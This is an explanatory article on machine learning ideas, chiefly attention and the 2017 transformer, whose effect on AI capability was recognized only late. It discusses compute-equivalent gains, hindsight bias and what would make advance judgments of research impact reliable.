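# Machine learning ideas whose capability significance went unrecognized at publication

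## What it means to miss an idea's effect on AI capability

In machine learning, programs learn skills from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Several ideas that today's most capable AI systems depend on first appeared as modest or narrow results, such as a fix for machine translation of long sentences or a way to train deeper image-recognition networks. Their effect on what AI can do became clear only later, often after other people had combined them and run them at far greater scale. Researchers expected much from other ideas that changed little, and they predicted a few of the large jumps in capability.

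It matters how well people can tell these cases apart in advance, because some proposed agreements would restrict AI research based on its expected effect. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit research that advances toward AI far more capable than people. A regulator enforcing such a rule would have to judge a project's effect before anyone had run its main experiments.

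### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through many layers of simple units. The strength of each connection between units is an adjustable number called a parameter, and large networks have billions of them. To train a network, a computer runs it on examples and measures the error in its output, called the loss. The computer then works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, shifts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with new examples.

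For a language model the examples are text and the task is to predict the next word. *A History of Large Language Models*, an essay on the academic origins of these systems, works through a sentence of Virginia Woolf's that begins "Intellectual freedom". After the word "intellectual", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability that it gave to the word that really comes next:

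loss = −ln p("freedom")

A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 on this word, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Developers average such values over a great deal of text to get the single figure that research papers report. (Working systems predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems at length. They compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

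All this takes arithmetic, and the unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. The word causes confusion because the same letters also serve for a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) separates the two as a stock and a flow: a machine that runs at one petaFLOPS performs 10¹⁵ operations each second, and after a day it has completed 86,400 petaFLOP. Training compute is a stock, the total over the whole run. A standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of openly available models, multiplies three numbers:

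training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which required about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The one-petaFLOPS machine would need about 55 years to train it.

### How much an idea matters

An idea's capability significance is how much it increases what AI systems can do or reduces the compute they need to do it. Reducing compute counts because a team that can reach last year's performance with half the compute will normally still use all the compute it has and get a better model.

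Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an idea reduces the training compute needed for a given performance. Suppose the usual method reaches a certain loss after 10²² FLOP and a new method reaches it after 5 × 10²¹. The new method needs half the compute, so its gain is 2. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe the same saving as a doubling of "effective compute" and estimate that better image-recognition algorithms doubled it roughly every nine months.

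In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe calculating a technique's gain by measuring the performance of a model trained with compute C, then measuring it again with the technique added and C unchanged. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated larger amount of compute the old method would have needed to match the improved score.

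That procedure yields one number, which is enough only if the saving is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the old method with C. They compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which both designs needed more compute to reach. A gain that changes with the amount of training compute is called scale-dependent, and a small test can badly understate it. The networks had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the direction of the effect is better established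 than its size in the largest models.

Compute-equivalent gain is a useful measure with some known limitations. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly, while many techniques help in only one domain. Their estimates for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, are more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many more. They derived these figures from other people's published results and do not place high confidence in any single one. The measure also barely captures some valuable ideas. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, and normalization methods whose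 main benefit is keeping training runs from breaking down.

Capability significance is easy to confuse with scientific merit, benchmark gains and citation counts. A careful explanation of why a known method works may be excellent science without making AI systems any more capable, while a trick with no theory behind it may halve the cost of training. Benchmark gains mislead because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, five percentage points on one test can reflect a larger improvement than five points on another. Citation counts reflect what other authors found worth mentioning, which includes datasets and surveys as well as methods. Citations also come too late to serve as a forecast, and an idea that a company keeps to itself gets none.

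### Who failed to recognize what

Calling an idea "unrecognized" leaves open who missed its significance and what they missed. The authors may have grasped its importance while their employer did not, or a rival laboratory may have understood it better than either. Each group leaves different evidence. Authors leave a paper's stated purpose and its remarks on future work, though they may have left out larger hopes to get the paper through review. Reviewers leave scores and comments, but a conference asks them whether the work is sound and original, so a lukewarm review is not quite a failed forecast of capability. For employers and rivals, the evidence is how many people and chips they assigned to the idea, and how soon.

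The neural language model of 2003 shows why the distinction matters. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word while it learned a list of numbers for each word. Similar words got similar lists, so a sentence about a cat could inform predictions about a dog. *A History of Large Language Models* says the paper took roughly a decade to have its full impact. In 2010, the standard practical tool was still the n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences, and Mikolov and colleagues openly doubted that the field had made significant progress beyond it. Mnih and Teh, by contrast, wrote in 2012 that neural models performed better but few people used them because training took weeks even on moderately sized datasets.

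So at least some specialists knew the idea was good. They lacked its complements, meaning the other ideas, data, models or chips an idea needs before it shows much of its value. Opinion shifted late in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

Several of the more famous papers also received partial recognition. They won praise or quick adoption, but for a narrower purpose than the one that later made them important.

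| Idea | First paper | Stated purpose | First large-scale use in language systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Translating long sentences | Google's translation system, 2016 |
| Adam | December 2014 | Efficient training with noisy error signals | Google's translation system, 2016 |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Training very deep image-recognition networks | Google's translation system, 2016 |
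| Layer normalization | July 2016 | Faster, steadier training, above all of recurrent networks | OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, 2018 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Better translation with faster training | OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, 2018 |
| Scaling laws | December 2017 | Predicting how error falls with more data | OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | Better answers to multi-step problems | OpenAI's o1, 2024, trained to reason in steps |

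The last column involves some judgment. For instance, users prompted models to reason step by step long before o1, and what counts as large changed greatly over the decade. Even so, it is hard to say that the field ignored the ideas in the first three rows, since Google had all of them in one translation system within about two years. The field took longer to discover that they would help build systems that do far more than translate.

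The recognition lag is the time from an idea's publication until capable developers act on its significance. The diffusion lag starts later, at the first developer's demonstrated success with the idea, and ends when others use it. A long recognition lag suggests that the idea's value was hard to see, whereas a long diffusion lag may mean only that the successful developer kept quiet or that nobody else could afford to use the idea.

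### The four outcomes of an advance judgment

An advance judgment is an assessment of a project's impact on AI capabilities, made before its main experiments are run. Judging a project important is a correct alarm if it later raises capabilities a great deal, and a false alarm if it does not. Judging a project minor is a miss if it later raises capabilities a great deal, and a correct dismissal if it stays minor.

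Histories of machine learning include many misses because they make good stories, but they rarely mention minor papers that everyone correctly considered minor. A list of famous misses therefore can't provide an error rate. In an invented example, a panel assesses 1,000 proposals, 10 of which will turn out to matter greatly. It flags 60, including 6 of the 10, so it misses 4 important proposals, raises 54 false alarms and correctly dismisses 936 proposals. The panel has missed 40% of the important proposals, and nine out of ten of its alarms were false. A historian who later finds only the four misses can't work out either rate, because the panel would also have missed four if it had caught 96 important proposals out of 100, or none out of 4. A low number of misses doesn't prove skill either, since a panel that flagged all 1,000 proposals would miss nothing but raise 990 false alarms.

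A collection of missed ideas can show that people miss important ideas and how this happens. Estimating how often it happens also requires ordinary papers, along with judgments that people recorded at the time.

Even with such records, whether a dismissal counts as a miss depends on when it is judged. Somebody who dismissed the neural language model in 2003 would have looked right in 2010 and badly wrong by 2020. Some misses are also never discovered. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse but would make large ones better. If a laboratory drops such a method after testing it only on small models, and nobody else tries it on large ones, the dismissal counts as correct and the number of known misses understates the total.

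### Hindsight

Much of what people believe about who predicted what rests on memory, and psychologists have known for half a century that people misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, and did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union. The possible outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to reproduce their original estimates, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

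About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving a higher probability than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, but the groups were small and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The distortion was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with 57% remembering lower probabilities than they had given. Judging by the probabilities they remembered, the students had seldom been very surprised. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the effect again, both in people's memory of their own estimates and in comparisons between people who knew an outcome and people who did not.

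It is reasonable to raise one's estimate of an idea's prospects somewhat after it succeeds, because the success is evidence that they were better than they looked. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, where drawing a blue ball is evidence that blue was likelier than one had thought. The error is believing that one had held the higher estimate all along.

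*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. A researcher looking back on a breakthrough might therefore overstate both how strongly she believed in it and how unforeseeable it was for everyone else.

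In machine learning, the text of a paper, a dated review or a budget decision is much better evidence of what somebody expected than a later interview. But the people who hold dated records choose which ones to publish, and an old email that correctly predicted a success is much more likely to become public than one that predicted a success that never came.

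## Attention: a translation fix that became a general operation

Attention is a method that lets a neural network draw on different parts of its input at each step, in proportions it learns from examples. Most large language models today consist mainly of layers built around it. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced it for the much narrower purpose of helping a translation program cope with long sentences.

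### One vector for a whole sentence

The standard translation programs of the time were phrase-based. They stored large tables of phrases with their translations and combined many components that engineers tuned separately. A few groups wanted to replace these programs with one neural network. They used a design called the encoder-decoder, which the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) traces to work by Kalchbrenner and Blunsom in 2013.

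The encoder in the 2014 versions is a recurrent network (the LSTM is one type). It reads a sentence one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers, or vector, called its hidden state. The last hidden state has to represent the whole sentence. The decoder, a second recurrent network, starts from that vector and writes the translation word by word.

The vector that encodes a sentence has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that their English-to-French networks did fairly well on short sentences and much worse on longer ones, where a phrase-based system tended to score higher. One test sentence was about how a state could balance access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools, and the network's French version was about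 children's rights and a blood-collection company. They wrote that the most obvious explanation was that the vector lacked the capacity to encode a long, complicated sentence, so the network lost some of the topics.

### Score, normalize, average

Bahdanau and colleagues' model keeps a vector for every source word. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. The model joins their hidden states at word j into a vector hⱼ that describes the word and its surroundings. It then does three things before writing output word i.

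It first gives each source word a score for how relevant it is at this point:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's hidden state just before it writes the word, and a is a small neural network. Next, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Finally, the model takes the weighted average of the source vectors:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

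The decoder predicts the next word from cᵢ, its own state and the word it wrote last.

Suppose the model is translating "the man slept" into French. The numbers below are invented, and each source vector has two entries instead of the real model's 2,000.

| Source word | Vector h | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.705 |
| man | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.259 |
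| slept | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.368 | 0.035 |

The three exponentials add up to 10.475, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The average is then

c = 0.705 × (1, 0) + 0.259 × (0, 2) + 0.035 × (−1, 2) ≈ (0.67, 0.59)

Most of the weight is on "the", but the weight on "man" also helps, because French has several words for "the" and only the following noun shows that "l'" is the right one here. Once the decoder has written "l'", its state changes, and so do the scores. If the new scores are 2, 3 and 1, the weight on "man" rises to 0.67 and the average moves to about (0.15, 1.51), which lets the decoder write "homme".

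The training data doesn't need labels showing which French word corresponds to which English word. All three steps are smooth functions, so a small change in a score produces a small change in the loss, and ordinary training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model. A model that picked exactly one source word at each step would be harder to train, because the choice would jump from one word to another.

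### What the results showed in 2014

The standard measure of translation quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Bahdanau and colleagues trained each design twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, and compared them with Moses, a phrase-based system. The networks' vocabularies contained only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, so a separate column gives scores for sentences without words outside those vocabularies.

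| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, known words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Encoder-decoder | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | not applicable | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The attention model trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. The plain model's scores dropped steeply on long sentences, while an attention model trained with the same 50-word limit showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one English example, a doctor could admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The plain model's French translation changed the basis to his state of health, while the attention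 model translated the phrase correctly.

In their conclusion, the authors called the design a promising step toward better machine translation and a better understanding of natural language. The model has to score every source word for every output word, which is practical when most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but they warned that it "may limit the applicability of the proposed scheme to other tasks". A 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation needs 900 scores, while a 3,000-word document with an equally long translation would need 9 million.

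It wasn't clear that translation needed attention. In the same month, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported better scores from a Google system that encoded each sentence as one fixed vector. It scored 30.59 with a single model and 34.81 with five models combined. The system read the source sentence backwards, which put its first words close to the first words of the translation, and the paper reported that the network then had no trouble with long sentences. The network was also large for the time, with 384 million parameters and a vocabulary of 80,000 French words, so the comparison is weak evidence about attention itself. But someone who read both papers that September could reasonably have concluded that a bigger network and reversed word order were enough. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had themselves worked on another remedy, described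 in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), which cut long sentences into short clauses and translated those.

A year later, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a fairer comparison. Its baseline English-to-German system already reversed the source sentences and scored 14.0. Adding attention raised the score to 16.8. Two refinements, which fed earlier attention results back into the network and limited attention to a window of nearby words, raised it to 19.0. After these results, it was hard to argue that reversing the source sentence made attention unnecessary.

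### An intern's project

In December 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published an email from Bahdanau about how he came up with attention. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* quotes much of it. Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. He first thought of using two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, but that was too complicated to build in the five weeks he had left. A simpler version, in which both cursors advanced together, worked, but he found it inelegant. Then he remembered translation exercises from his English lessons at school, in which he had looked back and forth between the two texts. This gave him the idea of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor, which worked on the first try.

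Dzmitry Bahdanau called the model RNNSearch. The team hurried to publish because they knew Google was ahead, with a system that ran on eight GPUs while theirs ran on one. Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last drafts, and it appears in only one passage of the method section.

In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), Cho recalls sensing that the idea would work when Bahdanau was only halfway through explaining it, and says they had confirmed it three or four days later. He also describes playing with a demonstration of the finished system, in which he replaced the word before "Korea" with a marker for an unknown word and made the model fill the gap. The model produced "South Korea" when the country was described as a friend of the United States, and "North Korea" when it was described as an enemy. Cho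 says this showed him that the models had picked up knowledge about the world as well as how to translate.

Both accounts come from people who already knew the outcome, so reports of Cho's early confidence deserve some caution. The modest scale of the work is better documented, because the paper lists the hardware. The longest training run took 252 hours on a Quadro K6000, a chip with a top speed of about 5 trillion operations per second. The whole run therefore used less than 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than 1/300,000 of the compute used to train the small Qwen3-8B model.

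Bahdanau later admitted that he had lacked the foresight to see that attention could work at a lower level, as "the core operation in representation learning". In his model, recurrent networks built the description of each word, and attention only carried those descriptions to the decoder. He didn't consider using attention to build them as well. His account is easier to believe than a claim of early insight would be, because it does him no particular credit and agrees with what he and his co-authors wrote at the time.

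### From translation to pictures and sentence pairs

Other uses followed within months. Xu, Ba and colleagues applied the same three steps to image captioning in *Show, Attend and Tell* (February 2015). An image-recognition network produced one vector for each region of a picture, and the decoder took a weighted average of these vectors before producing each word of the caption. The method set new records on three benchmarks. It also let the researchers see which part of a picture had the most weight when the model made a mistake, such as captioning one photograph "A woman holding a clock in her hand."

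Cho and Bengio, who had co-written that work, soon described the idea in general terms. In *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks*, Cho, Courville and Bengio (2015) used a single set of equations to cover translation, image captions, video descriptions and speech recognition. The input could be any set of vectors that each described a place or a moment. Ten months after the translation paper, they were presenting attention as a general way to match parts of an output to parts of an input. Recurrent networks still produced the text in all these systems.

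Luong and colleagues simplified the scoring step. One of their versions dropped the small scoring network and multiplied the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the results:

score = s · h

In the worked example, a decoder state of (2, 0.5) gives the scores in the table. For "slept", 2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = −1. This operation, the dot product, is fast on a GPU, which can compute a great many dot products at once as a single matrix multiplication. In November 2015, *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* cited four recent papers for the view that attention was "crucial" in models that turn one sequence into another.

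In June 2016, four Google researchers took the more radical step of dropping the recurrent network. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model scored every word of the first sentence against every word of the second with a dot product, compared each word with a weighted average of the words in the other sentence, and added up the results. The basic version ignored word order, yet it matched or beat every earlier model on the standard benchmark with almost ten times fewer parameters. Adding self-attention, which lets words within the same sentence attend to one another, improved it further. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four researchers, later co-wrote the transformer paper, which made self-attention the centre of the network.

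### Several versions at once

Other researchers were developing similar ideas. In 2013, Alex Graves trained a network to produce handwriting from typed text, using a soft window that slid along the letters. The window could move only forwards, which suits handwriting but not translation, where the order of words often changes. Sutskever and colleagues described Bahdanau's method as "an elegant variant" of Graves's. In October 2014, the month after the translation paper, Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind published Neural Turing Machines, which described networks that read from a separate memory by taking weighted averages of its contents. That same month, researchers at Facebook published Memory Networks, which described a system that answered questions by searching through stored sentences. Bengio told Turing Post that his group also knew of earlier networks that focused on parts of an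 image.

Jürgen Schmidhuber claims that attention originated much earlier. In the early 1990s he described a network that changes the connections of a second network as it reads a sequence. In 2021 researchers showed that this design is equivalent to a simplified form of self-attention. Turing Post found no evidence that his work had influenced the Montreal group.

Bahdanau says that his group arrived at the weighted average independently of Neural Turing Machines and Memory Networks, and that somebody would have found it anyway once GPUs were good enough. The timing supports him, since three groups published ways for a network to look things up in a store of vectors within about two months. Stopping any one project would probably have delayed the idea very little. But none of the three groups proposed a language model built mainly out of attention, and nearly three years passed before anybody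 published the transformer, so the argument doesn't extend to that later step.

### Was there anything to see?

The authors may have missed attention's wider significance because they were focused on translation, which needs a link between a source text and a target text, and attention was a very good one. The title, the name RNNSearch, the warning about other tasks and Bahdanau's admission all fit this explanation. If so, their narrow focus didn't last long. Two of the three authors were using attention on images within five months and had a general formulation within ten.

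Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio didn't anticipate that attention could replace the recurrent network, though there may have been little evidence of this in September 2014. Recurrent networks process words in order, because each hidden state depends on the one before, and Cho says this made them very hard to scale up. Adding attention to a recurrent network increased the computation without removing this bottleneck. Cho, Courville and Bengio wrote in 2015 that soft attention has no computational advantage, which was true of the systems they described. The advantage appears once the recurrent network is removed, because a chip can then process all the words of a text at the same time.

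The transformer also relies on the Adam training method, residual connections and layer normalization, all of which came out after the attention paper. The neural language model of 2003 was likewise published before the tools that would complement it were available. *A History of Large Language Models* notes that Bengio's team had to train it on ordinary processors, without software that works out the parameter changes automatically. Bahdanau had both a GPU and such software, which helps explain how an intern could test a new design in a few days.

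Hardware alone is a weaker explanation. Google was already training one translation model on eight GPUs in 2014, and the sentence-comparison model of 2016 was small. That smaller model suggests that a model could rely mainly on attention for at least one language task well before anyone tried this for generating text. So the parts were probably available for a period, perhaps from late 2015, when few people saw what they could build with them. A direct test would be to train an attention-only translator using only the methods and chips of 2014. If it beat the recurrent networks of that year, the authors overlooked something within their reach. If it failed, an expert judging the project in 2014 could have foreseen its importance only by also predicting several inventions that other people hadn't yet made.

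## The 2017 transformer paper: what its authors, reviewers and Google saw

The transformer is a neural network design that relates the words of a text to one another through attention, without a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a faster and more accurate way to translate between languages. All eight authors did the work at Google. Several have since described what they and their colleagues expected, and the conference published its reviews, so readers can compare how the authors, their colleagues and the reviewers judged the idea.

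### Comparing every word with every other

Bahdanau's translator used recurrent networks to build the description of each word. The transformer uses attention for that too. In self-attention, the network replaces each word's vector with a weighted average drawn from all the words in the same text. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post on Google's research blog, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network must process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant, while self-attention connects the two words in a single step.

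The network first multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which produces three new vectors called a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every word. It then turns these scores into weights with softmax and averages the values using those weights. The formula for all words at once is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

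Q, K and V each have one row per word, so QKᵀ is a square table with a score for every pair of words. Each key has dₖ entries. In the invented example below, dₖ is 4, so the network divides each score by √dₖ, which is 2.

| Word | Score for "bank" | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Weight without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| crossing | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| river | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | 0.980 |

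The new vector for "bank" comes mostly from the value for "river". Without scaling down the scores, "river" would get almost all the weight. A dot product adds up one term per entry, so longer keys tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries and divided the scores by 8. They suspected that without this step, softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one word. When that happens, small changes in the scores barely affect the output and training makes little progress.

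The network runs this operation eight times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, which is called multi-head attention. Each copy works with vectors one-eighth of the full size, so all eight together take about as much computation as one full-size copy. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers, and the decoder also uses attention to draw on the encoder's output. A weighted average does not depend on word order, so the network adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's position.

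### Why this suits parallel chips

A recurrent network processes text in order, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. In a self-attention layer, no word's result depends on another's, so the chip can compute all the scores at once. Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n words with d entries per vector. The table uses their formulas, n²d for self-attention and nd² for recurrence, with d = 512 and constant factors left out.

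| | Self-attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that must happen one after another | A fixed number | Grows with n |
| Steps connecting the first and last words | A fixed number | Grows with n |
| Arithmetic for 50 words | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Arithmetic for 5,000 words | 12.8 billion | 1.3 billion |

Self-attention needs less arithmetic than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer than 512 words, as almost any sentence does. It needs more for long documents, a problem Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had warned about in 2014. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby words in such cases.

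The decoder can also process a whole sentence at once during training, because the correct translation is already available. It predicts every word at the same time, and a mask sets the weights on later words to zero so that it can't copy the answer. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to produce one word after another, and "Attention Is All You Need" lists making generation less sequential as a goal for later research.

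### Translation scores and training cost

The researchers trained a base model with 65 million parameters for 12 hours and a big model with 213 million for three and a half days, each on one machine with eight GPUs. They estimated training compute by multiplying the training time, the number of GPUs and each GPU's approximate speed.

| System | BLEU, English to German | FLOP | BLEU, English to French | FLOP |
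|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, the base model beat Google's recurrent system by 2.7 points with about one-seventh of the compute. But in French it scored lower than all the earlier systems in the table, though it used far less compute. The abstract gives the big model's French score as 41.8, while the running text gives 41.0. The lower score would put it slightly behind the combined ConvS2S models. Co-author Niki Parmar recalls that the French numbers came in about five minutes before the team submitted the paper.

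These experiments took little compute. Training the base model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is below the upper bound of 5 × 10¹⁸ for Bahdanau's longest run in 2014. The model scored 38.1 BLEU in English-to-French translation, compared with 28.45 for Bahdanau's. Some of that difference comes from splitting rare words into pieces, which let the transformer handle words outside a fixed list. Even so, a shortage of compute can't be the main reason that nobody published a transformer before 2017.

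The paper's only experimental evidence that the design was good for more than translation came from a test on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With almost no adjustment for the task, a four-layer transformer scored 92.7 when also trained on automatically parsed text. The best specialized parser scored 93.3.

### No better than the old design, at first

Jakob Uszkoreit, who started the project, says he began thinking about self-attention around 2014. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a small model for comparing sentences. His colleagues were eager to use it in Google's products. He wanted to try it on much larger tasks, but none of them were interested. His father, a well-known computational linguist, also had doubts about abandoning recurrent networks.

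Over lunch in 2016, Uszkoreit suggested self-attention to Illia Polosukhin, who needed a model fast enough to answer questions on Google's search page within milliseconds. Ashish Vaswani joined them, and the three wrote a design document titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". Llion Jones, who joined later, described the project to Mat Kelcey, the colleague who had first told him about self-attention. Kelcey said he wasn't sure it would work, which he now calls "basically the biggest incorrect prediction of my life".

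His doubt was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Uszkoreit says the team's first translation model was only about as good as the best LSTM-based systems. Then Noam Shazeer, who had worked at Google since 2000, overheard some of the team discussing the project as he walked down a corridor. He joined them and wrote his own version of the code, which produced a much better model.

According to a note in the paper, Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of marking positions. The note also credits Parmar with tuning and testing countless versions of the model, and software built by Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with "greatly improving results". Jones said on a 2024 NVIDIA panel that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better.

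The paper's tests show how much these details mattered. Replacing the eight attention copies with a single large one lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU points. Leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorize its examples, lowered it by 1.2. The base model's lead over the best earlier German result was also about 0.9 points. The researchers measured these drops and the lead on different sets of sentences, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but getting either detail wrong could have eliminated the lead.

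A panel judging the project in early 2017 would have had to rely on the design document and a model that tied with its rivals. The team already had the central idea of replacing recurrence with self-attention, but whether it would beat recurrent networks depended on engineering choices they had yet to make and on a chance encounter in a corridor. The panel could have described the project accurately but would have had no good way to predict the result.

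### What the authors expected

The authors seem to have hoped for more than the paper's experiments suggest. Vaswani recalls telling Gomez, while they were writing it, that the work would go beyond translation and that a single design should eventually handle speech, audio and vision. Gomez said on the NVIDIA panel that the aim of handling every type of data had been there "on day zero".

Both men were speaking after the transformer had become famous, but some written evidence from 2017 supports them. In the paper's conclusion, the team said they planned to apply attention-based models to other tasks, including ones with images, audio and video. Uszkoreit says the team obsessed over this passage because they understood that the work was potentially "quite a big deal". In his August 2017 blog post, he wrote that they had already started on images and video.

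So these authors foresaw that the transformer could process many kinds of data. But they did not write in either the paper or the blog post that a very large transformer, trained only to predict text, would learn to answer questions, write essays and program computers.

Shazeer came closer to recognizing the transformer's potential. Kaiser recalls that around the time of publication, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that the company abandon its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its main product, and train a huge transformer instead. Kaiser thought the idea was ridiculous. His memory of his own reaction is fairly credible, since it doesn't flatter him, but no published document from 2017 records exactly what Shazeer proposed. Although the two men had built the model together and seen the same results, they disagreed completely about what it could become.

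### Three reviews and a crowded poster

The team submitted the paper to NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference. Parmar remembers one positive review, one extremely positive one, and one that amounted to "This is OK". NIPS's page for *Attention is All you Need* (2017) includes the text of all three reviews, but not the scores.

The first reviewer called the paper "a clear accept" and expected it to affect language research almost instantly. None of the techniques struck the reviewer as very new, but combining them and getting the details right was "a major achievement". The reviewer had spent a lot of time rebuilding the model and had run into trouble, which is independent evidence that the published idea was hard to turn into a working system. Important settings appeared in the released code but not in the paper, and a simple training method that worked for LSTMs seemed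 to fail with the transformer.

The second reviewer praised an "entirely novel architecture" and the shorter training time. The reviewer also asked for clearer definitions, tests of whether differences between versions were statistically significant, and results on long sentences to check the claim that self-attention connects distant words more easily. The third reviewer wrote a short summary, found the paper easy to follow and hoped for a more detailed version. This is probably the review Parmar remembers as lukewarm.

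None of the three reviewers mentioned images or audio, much larger models, or training on unlabeled text, but the conference hadn't asked them to forecast such developments. They did judge whether the work was good and would matter for language processing, and the first reviewer was emphatically right about that. That reviewer's prediction wasn't fully independent, however, because the paper had been public since June. The reviewer noted that it was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to reproduce it.

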